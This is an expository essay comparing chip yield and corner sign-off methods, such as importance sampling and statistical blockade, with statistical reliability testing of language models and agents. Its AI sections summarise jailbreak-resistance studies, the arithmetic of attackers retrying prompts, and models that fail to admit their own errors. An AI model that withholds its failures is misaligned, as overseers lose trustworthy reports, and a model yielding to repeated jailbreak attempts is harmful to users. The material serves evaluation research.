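The largest change since Kahng's survey is that design teams can now buy tools that estimate the yield of a whole chip. Chuang described a combination of POCV and machine learning that runs a full-chip Monte Carlo analysis in hours, if not minutes. Cadence has a competing product, and McLellan (2021), in *Tempus*, presents that product's statistical measure as a complement to conventional slack, not a replacement. One design used 8% less power and nearly 12% less area when signed off with the new measure at three sigmas than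 with classic sign-off at four. Because the sigma target changed along with the method, this comparison does not show how much of the savings came from the method. All of these figures come from the companies that sell the tools, and none of the sources reports how many firms now sign off on a yield figure.

Designers still use corners at the newest chip generation. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* lists the number and maturity of a foundry's corner models among the things that allow reliable statements about timing. Preparing libraries for many corners takes a lot of computing time. *SetupKit* reports that characterizing a set of 22-nanometer gates at 16 corners took the equivalent of 720 days on one processor core with standard methods and 290 with its own. Designers have therefore added statistics to corner analysis in the sign-off process, largely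 as Najm hoped.

### Chips that adjust their own voltage

Designers can also reduce the margin they need by letting each chip compensate for its own variation. In adaptive voltage scaling (AVS), sensors on the chip monitor its timing. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the supply starts at a low voltage and rises by one step each time the sensors detect a timing violation. A slow chip ends up at a higher voltage than a fast one, and both run at the required clock speed.

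Kahng called AVS a "game-changer" and said its adoption was nearly universal. It lets designers check for late signals at typical corners instead of slow ones, particularly once a manufacturing process is mature. It also makes failure harder to define. If a signal is late in simulation but would arrive on time at a higher voltage, the company has to decide whether that counts as a violation.

AVS turns much of the process variation between chips into a difference in power consumption, because slow chips need more voltage. A chip that needs more than the permitted maximum still fails. The savings come from the chips that no longer run at a voltage chosen for the worst one. A case study by the vendor proteanTecs, *Datacenter Chipmaker Achieves Double-Digit Power Reduction with Next-Gen Voltage Scaling*, reports that a maker of 5-nanometer networking chips went from 650 millivolts to an average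 of 608. The power used for switching fell by 12.5%, as expected if it rises with the square of the voltage.

Large AI chips may offer more room for this. According to a 2025 lecture notice from RWTH Aachen, chips drawing around a kilowatt now get their own voltage regulators, whereas many smaller chips used to share one. A shared regulator has to suit the slowest chip it supplies.

AVS can also compensate for wear. Transistors slow down over years of use, and a higher voltage restores their speed but makes them age faster. Chan, Chan and Kahng (2014), in *On Aging-Aware Signoff for Circuits With Adaptive Voltage Scaling*, identify a new problem this creates for sign-off. To choose a corner for an old chip, the designer needs to know how much the chip has aged. That depends on its past voltages, which in turn depend on how much it aged. Kahng explains that assuming too little aging leads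 to a chip that uses more energy over its life, while assuming too much leads to a larger chip than necessary.

The problem was still open in 2026. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* criticizes existing systems for estimating wear from the maximum voltage, which often overstates the wear. These systems also raise the voltage after every timing violation. Neural networks can often tolerate the errors that violations cause, so on a chip that runs them, some of these increases use power and speed up aging for no benefit.

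## How do chip designers estimate failures too rare to simulate?

Memory arrays need some of the lowest failure rates in chip design because they repeat one cell millions of times. The fast memory on a processor is usually static random-access memory (SRAM), in which six transistors typically hold each bit. Suppose an array has *N* cells, each fails independently with probability *p*, and there are no spare cells to replace bad ones. Its yield is

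*Y* = (1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ e^(−*Np*).

A 64-megabit array has about 67 million cells. For 99% of such arrays to have no failing cell, *Np* must be about 0.01, so each cell's failure probability must be about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in 6.7 billion. On a bell curve, that is the share beyond 6.3 sigmas. *Importance sampling for high speed statistical Monte-Carlo simulations* gives a similar target of one bad cell in 10 billion for losing only 0.1% of 10-megabit memories.

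Plain Monte Carlo sampling cannot measure such rates. With *n* draws, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate *p*, is about 1/√(*np*). Reducing that error to 10% takes 100/*p* draws, enough to see about 100 failures. The 64-megabit array would need 670 billion simulations. Dolecek, Qazi and colleagues, in *Breaking the Simulation Barrier*, took two months to run 40 million simulations of a memory cell, and at that pace 670 billion would take about 2,800 years. They describe 100/*p* draws as giving 90% accuracy with 90% confidence, which somewhat overstates the confidence. An estimate falls within one standard error of the truth only about 68% of the time, and 90% confidence would take about 270/*p* draws.

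### Making failures common

Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from a proposal distribution, in which failures are common, and correcting for the change afterward. Write *f*(*x*) for the original probability density of the transistor parameters *x*, *g*(*x*) for the proposal, and *I*(*x*) for a function that equals one if the cell fails and zero if it works. Then

*p* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *f*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *I*(*x*) [*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] *g*(*x*) d*x*.

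The second integral is an average over draws from *g*, so an engineer can estimate it from *n* such draws:

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *w*(*xᵢ*), where *w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).

The ratio *w* is the weight of a draw. If the proposal makes some failure a thousand times more likely than it really is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as *g* is above zero wherever real failures can occur. The engineer must also calculate *f* at every draw. Chip designers can get a formula for *f* from a statistical model of the manufacturing process, but nobody has such a formula for the requests that users will send to a language model.

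Take the simplest case, a circuit with one normally distributed parameter that fails beyond 5 sigmas. The failure rate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling needs about 350 million draws for a 10% error. Now move the center of the bell curve to the failure boundary, at 5. About half the draws fail, and the weight of a draw is

*w*(*x*) = e^(−*x*²/2) / e^(−(*x*−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5*x*).

At the boundary this is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, and it shrinks further out. The precision depends on the average of the squared weights, counting draws that don't fail as zero. Completing the square in the exponent gives

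∫₅^∞ *w*(*x*)² *g*(*x*) d*x* = e²⁵ [1 − Φ(10)] ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹³,

which is 6.7 times *p*². The squared relative error after *n* draws is therefore (6.7 − 1)/*n*, and an error of 10% takes only about 570 draws.

The same calculation for other proposals shows how much the choice of center matters.

| Center of the proposal, in sigmas | Draws needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 350 million |
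| 3 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 570 |
| 7 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 120 million |

With the center at 10, almost every draw fails, but only about one in 300,000 lands between 5 and 5.5 sigmas, where 93% of failures on real chips would lie. The other failures drawn have tiny weights, so an engineer who stopped after 1,000 draws would typically get an estimate thousands of times too low.

### Where to center the proposal

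A real cell has at least six varying parameters, one threshold voltage per transistor, and nobody knows in advance which combinations make it fail. Kanj, Joshi and Nassif (2006), in *Mixture importance sampling and its application to the analysis of SRAM designs*, brought a cautious form of importance sampling to memory design. The same three engineers describe the steps in an IBM patent, *Method and computer program for efficient cell failure rate estimation* (Joshi, Kanj and Nassif, 2008). The program first scatters points uniformly over the range of possible parameters and simulates each one. When it has found enough failures, it takes their average position, μ, as the new center. It then draws from a mixture of three distributions:

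*g*(*x*) = λ₁*f*(*x*) + λ₂*U*(*x*) + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) *f*(*x* − μ).

The last term is the original distribution moved to the failures. The uniform distribution *U* puts some draws everywhere in the range, so the analysis has no "dead spots." Including the original distribution *f* limits the weights, because *g* is never smaller than λ₁*f* and so no weight can exceed 1/λ₁. If *f* has a 10% share, every weight is at or below 10.

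The average position of the failures is not the best center, though. Uniform points fail at wildly improbable parameter values as readily as at plausible ones, so their average tends to lie too deep in the failure region, and the table above shows what that can cost. Dolecek and colleagues look for the most probable failure instead. They rely on a principle from the theory of large deviations, that a rare event, when it happens, almost always happens in its most likely way. For independent Gaussian parameters, the density falls with distance from the mean, so the most likely failure is the nearest one when each parameter is measured in its own sigmas. Their program collects points at which the cell is on the verge of failing and picks the shift *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*₆) with the smallest

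Σ *sᵢ*²/σᵢ².

The method is called norm minimization because the sum is the square of a distance, or norm. The program then moves the bell curves by *s* and draws samples until the standard error falls to 10% of the estimate.

Dolecek and colleagues tested this on a simulated 32-nanometer cell by estimating how often it would lose its bit at a supply of 0.4 volts. Forty million plain simulations gave 3.1 failures per million, and importance sampling gave 3.0. Their conference slides say importance sampling took 4,000 simulations, half of them for the search, and ran in 10 minutes. The paper reports a 10,000-fold speedup but lists 10,000 simulations for the method, which would make the speedup 4,000-fold.

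The search found several different shifts, all about 4.8 sigmas long, that worked equally well. The distance alone would have underestimated the failure rate, because a single bell curve has only about 0.8 parts per million beyond 4.8 sigmas, roughly a quarter of the cell's actual rate.

Engineers often quote such results in sigmas, which makes errors look small. At 0.3 volts, the two methods differed by 1.5% in sigmas but 20% in failure rate. Dolecek and colleagues consider a block of 500,000 cells that can correct three bad ones. If its designer underestimates the cell's sigma level by 5%, the predicted yield falls from 93% to 38%.

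### Simulating only the tail

Importance sampling of this kind gives the failure rate for one specification, so an engineer who wants to try another limit has to run it again. *Two Fast Methods for Estimating the Minimum Standby Supply Voltage* (Wang, Singhee and colleagues, 2010) gives this as a reason to use a method that models the entire tail. Amith Singhee and Rob Rutenbar introduced that method at a conference in 2007, before their journal article *Statistical Blockade* (2009).

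Drawing a random cell takes almost no computation compared with simulating it, so statistical blockade simulates only some of the cells it draws. The program first simulates about 1,000 cells and uses them to train a classifier, which predicts from a cell's parameters whether it will be among the worst. It then draws many more cells and simulates only those the classifier flags. To study the worst 1% of cells, the program has the classifier flag roughly the worst 3%, because the classifier makes mistakes.

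The last step is to fit a curve to the simulated tail. Extreme value theory shows that, for most distributions, the amount *z* by which a value exceeds a high threshold *t* approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution. In the form that Wang and colleagues use,

P(excess > *z*) = (1 − *ξz*/*β*)^(1/*ξ*),

where *β* sets the scale and *ξ* determines how quickly the tail thins out. When *ξ* is close to zero, the formula becomes e^(−*z*/*β*). If 1% of cells exceed the threshold, the share that exceed it by more than 10*β* is then 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 2 million.

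Blocking 99% of the draws still leaves too many simulations for memory, because a six-sigma cell is one in a billion and 1% of a billion is 10 million. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat the process, using the worst 1% of cells to train a stricter classifier that finds the worst 0.01%, then using those to train another that finds the worst 0.0001%. On a cell from a commercial 90-nanometer process, this took 41,721 simulations instead of a billion. They were estimating the lowest supply voltage at which the cell keeps its bit, and they calculate that their fitted curve gives that voltage to within 5%, with 95% confidence, out to 6.6 sigmas.

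They also show why an engineer shouldn't simply fit a familiar distribution to a few thousand ordinary simulations. The gamma distribution fitted best of those they tried at 90 nanometers, but it overestimated the voltage beyond 6 sigmas, and it no longer fitted well on a 45-nanometer cell. The Pareto curve agreed out to 8 sigmas with a separate formula they derived from how much electrical noise a cell can tolerate. That agreement is good evidence for the curve, but it doesn't test the model of transistor variation, which both calculations share.

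### Exaggerating the variation

Sun, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Fast statistical analysis of rare circuit failure events via scaled-sigma sampling*, estimate the failure rate without searching for the failures. They multiply the standard deviation of the parameters by a factor *s*, which makes failures common in every direction, and infer the true rate from the inflated rates.

The one-parameter circuit that fails beyond 5 sigmas shows the idea. If *s* is 2, the limit is only 2.5 of the new sigmas away, and one draw in 161 fails. If *s* is 3, one in 21 fails. For a distant limit on a bell curve, the failure rate follows roughly

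ln *P*(*s*) ≈ *a* + ln *s* − *c*/*s*².

Solving for *a* and *c* from the two exaggerated rates and setting *s* to 1 gives an estimate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, compared with a true rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. That is fairly close for an estimate based on rates that a few thousand draws can measure, but the extrapolation magnifies errors. If chance produces 10% too many failures at *s* = 2, the estimate rises by 84%. More draws and more values of *s* reduce this problem, but they can't correct a formula that doesn't suit the circuit.

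Cadence offered scaled-sigma sampling in its design software by 2016, according to a post on its site, *Virtuoso Variation Option* (TeamADE, 2016). *An Efficient SRAM yield Analysis Using Scaled-Sigma Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Pang, Yao and Chai) combines the two approaches by adjusting both the center and the spread of the proposal during the search.

### What the speedups mean

The table lists the speedups over plain Monte Carlo sampling that the developers of these methods report.

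| Method | Circuit | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture importance sampling (Joshi and colleagues) | Memory cell | More than 10 |
| Norm minimization (Dolecek and colleagues) | 32 nm cell, holding a bit at 0.4 V | 10,000 |
| Norm minimization (Dolecek and colleagues) | 32 nm cell, reading and writing | 150 |
| *Statistical Blockade* | SRAM | 10 to 100 |
| Repeated blockade (Wang and colleagues) | 90 nm cell, at 6 sigmas | 24,000 |
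| Scaled-sigma adaptive sampling (Pang and colleagues) | 40 nm cell | 1,500 |
| Scaled-sigma adaptive sampling (Pang and colleagues) | Sense amplifier, which reads the cells | 1,811 |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the speedup depends heavily on how rare the failure is. The number of samples that plain sampling needs grows in proportion to 1/*p*, while the number needed with a well-centered proposal hardly changes. In the one-parameter example, importance sampling is about 220 times faster when the limit is at 3 sigmas and over 600,000 times faster when it is at 5. Norm minimization was only 150 times faster on reading and writing, partly because Dolecek and colleagues ran that test at a voltage where failures were common.

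### Failures in more than one place

Suppose the one-parameter circuit also fails below −5 sigmas. The true failure rate doubles, but a proposal centered at +5 will produce a sample in the second region only about once in 10²³ draws. In practice, the engineer's estimate will be half the true rate, with a small standard error. The engineer can't detect the mistake from the sample, because none of the draws used to calculate the standard error fell in the second region.

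Memory cells behave this way because a mismatch between the two halves of a cell makes it better at holding a one and worse at holding a zero, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues found that the worst 3% of their simulated cells formed two separate groups, which a single classifier would have trouble enclosing. They trained one classifier for each stored value and simulated every cell that either classifier flagged. Joshi and colleagues allow for several centers in one mixture. *Multiple Shift-vector Importance Sampling Method using Support Vector Machine and Clustering*, by Lee, Yun and colleagues at Samsung, presents a version of importance sampling with several shifts for dense memory chips.

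These remedies work for regions that the engineer expects or the initial search finds. The uniform part of a mixture helps the search when there are few parameters. If the uniform part misses a region, the original distribution in the mixture will still reach it, but no more often than plain sampling would.

### Hundreds of parameters

Most of the early successes involved six parameters. A detailed model may use 18 per cell, and a small array has hundreds. Each extra parameter can make the weights vary more. Suppose the 5-sigma example had extra parameters with no effect on failure, and an imperfect search misplaced the center by a tenth of a sigma in each. Each error would multiply the average squared weight by e^0.01. The engineer would need about 610 draws instead of 570 with six extra parameters, and 67 million with 1,152.

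The search for failures also gets harder as the number of parameters grows. Dolecek and colleagues scattered points uniformly within 4 sigmas of the mean in each parameter. With six parameters, these points lie about 6 sigmas from the mean, not far beyond the failures. With 1,152 parameters, they lie about 78 sigmas away, while the nearest failure may be only 4 or 5 sigmas from the mean.

Wu, Gong and colleagues compared several methods on two circuits in *A Fast and Provably Bounded Failure Analysis of Memory Circuits*. On a memory cell with 54 parameters, spherical sampling, another form of importance sampling, came within 18% of the Monte Carlo result, and statistical blockade came within 13%. On a sense amplifier with 117 parameters, the blockade classifier filtered out no samples, so the method was as slow as plain sampling. Spherical sampling gave failure rates between 25% and 31% whether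 the true rate was 8 in 1,000 or 8 in 100,000. Their own method, which limits the weights given to samples, stayed within 10% of the true rate in all three tests on the amplifier, but they warn that it may not work when there are several failure regions.

*OpenYield* ran four kinds of importance sampling on more realistic 45-nanometer circuits, counting a failure when writing a bit took too long. The table gives each method's estimate divided by the Monte Carlo estimate, so 1 is a perfect match. The Monte Carlo estimate was about 2 in 10,000 for all three circuits.

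| Method | One cell, 18 parameters | 6 cells, 108 parameters | 64 cells, 1,152 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm minimization | 0.9 | 14 | 44 |
| Adaptive importance sampling | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Adaptive clustering and sampling | 7.1 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Hyperspherical clustering and sampling | 210 | 2.8 | 73 |

The methods' own calculations put the relative error of each of these estimates at 7% or less. The text of *OpenYield* reports an error below 10% for adaptive clustering on the six-cell array, but according to the failure rates listed in the paper, that estimate was about five times too low.

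In *HOLMES*, Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call it false convergence when an estimate settles because the program keeps sampling the same wrong place. The usual stopping rule misses this because it measures only whether the estimate has settled. On an array with 756 parameters, one method settled on a failure rate of about 0.001% when the true rate was 0.88%. Another method, norm minimization, was accurate to within 8% on arrays with up to 756 parameters, but its estimate was about 25% too low at 864. At 1,152 parameters, it was about 42% too low based on the failure rates in the paper, although the paper states the error as 67.8%.

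*HOLMES* replaces the usual search with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network that classifies rows of data from a few examples. TabPFN predicts which parameter values will fail, and the program centers its proposal on the most probable of them. The estimates stayed within 5.9% of Monte Carlo on all five arrays. When the researchers replaced TabPFN with each of ten conventional classifiers on the array with 864 parameters, the errors ranged from 29% to 74%.

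These tests were far easier than real memory sign-off because the failure rates were between 0.26% and 3.6%. At 0.26%, plain sampling would need about 38,000 simulations to reach a 10% error. *HOLMES* used 13,000, about a third as many, while norm minimization used 40,800, more than plain sampling. Xing and colleagues also assume that one failure region dominates. Their results therefore do not show that the method would work at one failure in a billion, where checking it by plain sampling would take too many simulations to be practical.

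### A wrong model of the circuit

Even an exact estimate describes only the simulated circuit. *OpenYield* reviewed 45 recent papers on memory yield and found that over 85% used greatly simplified models. In its own simulations of an array with 256 rows, leaving out the resistance and capacitance of the wires made reading a bit look 18.7 times faster than it was. Designs optimized on simplified circuits sometimes missed their timing limits on realistic ones. Checking an estimate against Monte Carlo sampling can't reveal such an error if both use the same simulator.

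Small errors in the assumed variation also have a large effect on yield this far out in the tail. Suppose a designer places the failure limit of the 64-megabit array at 6.3 sigmas, for a yield of 99%, but the factory's true sigma is 5% larger than the model's. The limit is then 6 true sigmas away, the cells fail nearly seven times as often, and the yield is 94%. If the true sigma is 10% larger, the yield is 71%.

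## What in an AI model corresponds to a chip, a corner and a yield?

In memory design, the unit that passes or fails is clearly defined as a cell, an array of cells or a whole chip. In a language model, at least four things could count as the unit, and "yield" means something different for each. There is no agreed correspondence between the two fields, so the table matches them only by analogy.

| Unit | What yield means | Who needs the figure |
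|---|---|---|
| One output | Share of sampled answers that are acceptable | An operator who wants to know how many incidents to expect |
| One input | Share of inputs on which the model fails rarely enough, such as once in 1,000 draws | A user who sends the same kind of request every day |
| One conversation or agent task | Share of whole tasks completed without a failure | A business that lets an agent work unattended |
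| One training run | Share of runs of one training recipe that produce an acceptable model | A developer who will train again, or a regulator asked to approve the recipe |

### Counting outputs and counting tasks

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measured failures per output. Four models answered 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, 100 times per prompt at temperature zero, and a fifth model judged the answers. An answer failed if it was harmful or incoherent, or if it fell short of a clear refusal. Gemma 3N E4B, a small open-weight model, failed in 19.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS 20B in 7.8%. At those rates, 100,000 similar queries would produce about 19,500 failures from Gemma and 7,800 from GPT-OSS.

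As with chips, the failure rate depends on the specification. Nearly four-fifths of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text. If only harmful answers count as failures, Gemma's rate falls to 5.4% and GPT-OSS's to 1.3%, which makes Gemma's rate more than four times GPT-OSS's instead of two and a half times.

The same two models had scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 on a conventional test with three answers per prompt, and Broadwater concludes that such shallow tests hide differences in reliability. But the number of answers can't explain most of the gap between the two tests, because at the same temperature, three answers per prompt give a noisier average than 100 but the same expected value. Applying the conventional scoring rule to the longer test's results gives about 0.88 and 0.92, so something else probably differed between the tests. Repeated sampling does show which prompts a model fails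 on only occasionally, which three answers will often miss.

For an agent, the whole task is often the more useful unit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works unsupervised. The memory formula, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, gives the yield per task only if failures are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Under those conditions, an agent that fails on one step in 1,000 would complete 61% of 500-step tasks. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so the formula may be too pessimistic.

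### Random and systematic failures

The elicitation probability *q*(*x*) is the probability that a fixed input *x* produces the unwanted behavior when the model's output is sampled. If *q*(*x*) is close to 1, the failure is systematic, like that of a dead memory cell, and recurs on nearly every attempt. If *q*(*x*) is well below 1, the failure is random, like that of a weak cell, and appears on only some attempts.

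*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* separates the two kinds by scoring each task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of attempts that succeed, and averaging the scores. An agent that always fails the same tenth of its tasks gets a consistency of 1, while one that fails 10% of the time on every task gets 0.64.

Real agents have both kinds of failure. Sediqin and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt 87 professional tasks five times each, and it passed 19.3% of the attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have passed only about one task in 3,700 all five times. It actually passed 12 of the 87 tasks every time and another 12 only some of the time. The variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between attempts at the same task, so differences between tasks accounted for 78% of the variance.

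This affects how a tester should spend a budget. If *m* tasks are a random sample of the agent's work and the agent attempts each one *k* times, the standard error of its average score is

√[(0.143 + 0.040/*k*)/*m*].

With 87 tasks and one attempt each, the error is 4.6 percentage points. Making five attempts at each task reduces it only to 4.2, because repetition averages out the random part of the error but not the systematic part. Attempting five times as many tasks once each takes the same effort and reduces the error to 2.1.

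Some weaknesses are almost entirely systematic. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents on multi-stage data analysis, with three attempts per task. In one category, 11 of the agents had no task on which all three attempts were right, and the best agent got all three right on 11% of tasks.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split the errors of fixed models into a systematic part (bias) and a random part (variance). The random share grew as models reasoned longer or took more actions. If that holds generally, a larger share of the failures on long agent tasks will be ones that a second attempt can fix.

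Variation does not always mean the model is at fault, however. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that a sensible agent may also vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if the agent has no preference. An ambiguous question is more like an incomplete specification than a faulty chip. The researchers wrote 175 questions to avoid both ambiguity and indifference, and sampled 20 answers to each. Leading models took a single position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

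What looks random also depends on what the tester can control. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports repeated runs of identical models that always took the most likely token. The batch effect left only 12% to 58% of responses identical from run to run, and 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed. These changes nearly canceled out, so the overall rates hardly moved. A tester could therefore trust the average but still be wrong about a particular prompt.

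### One flaw in every copy

The largest difference between the fields is how copies are made. Random variation in manufacturing makes each chip slightly different, whereas a developer releases a model by copying one set of weights (the numbers set by training) exactly. Any flaw in the weights is therefore in every copy, like a bug in a chip's design.

Intel's Pentium processor had such a bug. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that it divided certain pairs of numbers incorrectly. The design lacked some entries in a lookup table, so chips built to it made the same errors. Byte magazine estimated that about one in 9 billion divisions of random numbers would go wrong, but some calculations triggered the bug often. Intel recalled the processors that December. Measuring the speed and power of more chips would not have revealed the bug.

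Shared flaws change the risk even when the average number of flawed units is the same. Suppose that 1% of chips are bad, independently of one another. Among a million chips, 10,000 will be bad, give or take 100. Now suppose that 1% of training runs produce a seriously flawed model, and a developer releases a million copies of the model from one run. The expected number of flawed copies is again 10,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. Testing 1,000 copies reveals no more than testing one copy 1,000 times.

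Unlike Intel, the developer can correct every copy on its own servers at once by replacing the weights, but copies that other people have downloaded stay as they are.

### How much training runs differ

If a released model is like a single chip, the training recipe is like the design and process that produced it. Researchers can measure how much models from the same recipe vary by repeating it with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training data.

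In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. A developer who checked only the success rate would have thought the models were much alike.

The recipe's yield depends on the minimum the developer sets. On average the models admitted 63% of their failures, with a standard deviation of about 19 points. If the developer requires at least 50% and the runs follow a bell curve, about three runs in four pass. Feng and colleagues also tried a penalty that kept the model close to its starting behavior on failed puzzles. The penalty cut the standard deviation to about 9 points and left the average roughly unchanged, which would raise the yield to over nine in ten. It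 also caused the models to solve somewhat fewer puzzles.

The spread seems to depend on how firmly the training specifies a behavior. When Feng and colleagues included a polite opening phrase in the training examples without any rule for its use, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. With the same seed and data, changing only how the software grouped its arithmetic, and therefore how it rounded, moved the share of admitted failures between 19% and 85%.

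Resistance to attack also varies. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models. The models came from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs on each set and two versions of the same safety training for each run. The researchers recorded how often each model failed to refuse about 3,200 adversarial prompts. The table gives the average prompt-by-prompt correlation between two models' results.

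| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed overall, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety training's seed for 19%. The type of attack that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from a second pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. A developer who retrains a model therefore can't rely on the old model's list of weaknesses, even with the same recipe.

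The training seed's share of the variation can change, so one can't measure it once and reuse the figure. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that the seed accounted for 6% of the variance in an image generator's rate of unsafe pictures with one set of training data and 55% with another. *PolyPythias* (2025), which added 45 pretraining runs to an existing set of small models, found that training was highly consistent overall but that a few runs were outliers. A manufacturer would want a yield figure to include such outliers.

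All these models are small, and larger ones may differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from different seeds gave to each next token. The larger models grew more alike again late in training, but the smaller ones never did. Models that agree on ordinary text may still differ in other behavior. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the spread in admitted failures was wider for a 7-billion-parameter model than for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, though two other model families did not show the same large spread.

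Measuring the spread takes many training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a standard deviation of about 5 points between reinforcement-learning runs that differed only in their seed. At that spread, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs of each method, and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 99. These numbers match the usual formula for comparing two averages, *n* ≈ 15.7(σ/δ)², where *n* is the number of runs of each method, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. Few developers could afford that many pretraining runs of a large model.

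### Which variation to bound and which to average

Chip designers average over manufacturing variation but bound the voltage and temperature. The table applies this rule to a language model.

| Source of variation | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Distribution | The software draws from known probabilities |
| Ordinary requests | Distribution | An operator can record a sample of them |
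| Requests from an attacker | Bound | The attacker looks for the worst input |
| Settings that customers may change | Bound | The developer has offered all of them |
| Training run | Distribution for a recipe | After release, only one run matters |
| Future changes in use | Neither | Nobody knows the distribution or its limits |

An attacker chooses the input but not the random draw, so it is natural to bound *q*(*x*) for every input in a stated set. The bound has to be very low, because attackers can try again. If *q*(*x*) is 1% and the draws are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

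The settings a customer chooses are the closest match to a chip's operating conditions, and the worst setting can be as hard to guess. In a preliminary test by Broadwater, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 7.6% as the temperature setting went from 0 to 1, but GPT-OSS's rate fell from about 8% to 3% as it went from 0 to 0.8. A tester who expected more randomness to cause more failures, and so checked only the highest temperature, would have missed the worse setting for GPT-OSS.

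Before training, a developer can treat the resulting model as a draw from a distribution. By release, the weights are fixed, and what matters is how this model behaves, even if 99% of other runs would have produced a better one. A chipmaker discards a bad chip, but a developer with one expensive run has a strong reason to repair the model instead.

Future use of an AI model fits neither the worst-case nor the statistical treatment. Last month's requests give a distribution for that month only, and no specification limits what people will ask next year.

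### What chips have and models lack

Corner checks rely on parameters with limits, such as supply voltage, and on circuits that usually behave smoothly between those limits. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and no ordering puts the dangerous ones at the ends. Two prompts that differ by one word can get opposite responses.

Chip designers also have a simulator and measured distributions before manufacturing. No comparable tool predicts how a planned training run will behave, and the few dozen repeated runs in the studies above are a small sample. The deployment distribution is equally uncertain before release, although operators can measure it later.

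The best reply to this list is that testers can run a finished AI model directly instead of simulating it. A chip designer's estimate depends on the accuracy of a circuit model, whereas a sampled answer comes from the AI model's actual weights. Sampling short answers is also cheap. Broadwater puts the cost of generating and judging 11,250 of them at about 95 cents, although a long agent task costs far more.

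A tester with access to the model's probabilities can go further. The probability of a complete output *y* = (*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) given the input *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

If each of 20 tokens has a probability of one in four, the whole output has a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion. The tester can calculate this in a single pass through the model, without waiting for the output to appear. Memory designers have no equally direct way to calculate the probability of a rare failure.

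This exactness applies to one output for one input. A failure such as giving dangerous advice can be worded in countless ways, and the tester would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. If the model reasons before it answers, the sum also has to include every line of reasoning that could lead to each answer. Even with exact values of *q*(*x*), the tester would still need the deployment distribution to calculate a failure rate and a search for the worst input to establish a bound.

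## What can worst-case testing and proof establish about a model?

A developer who wants to bound a model's behavior on its worst input can try to prove that no input in some set causes a failure, or search for one that does. Formal verification programs take a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and try to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between such programs. In a typical task, the program has to decide whether a network will classify an image the same way if every pixel changes by up to a small amount. It can report that the condition holds, produce an input that violates it, or run out of time. Programs gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

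The allowed changes form a box, as in chip design, but checking the corners of the box is not enough. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and the output

*y* = 1 − max(0, *x*) − max(0, −*x*).

At both corners *y* is 0, but in the middle it is 1. Many verification programs therefore calculate with ranges of values. Each of the two max terms lies between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between −1 and 1. This range is too wide to prove that *y* is never negative, so the program splits the box at *x* = 0. On each half, one of the terms is always zero, so *y* lies between 0 and 1, which completes the proof. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 contest, combines a more refined range calculation with this kind of splitting. In a large network, the number of pieces can double with every split.

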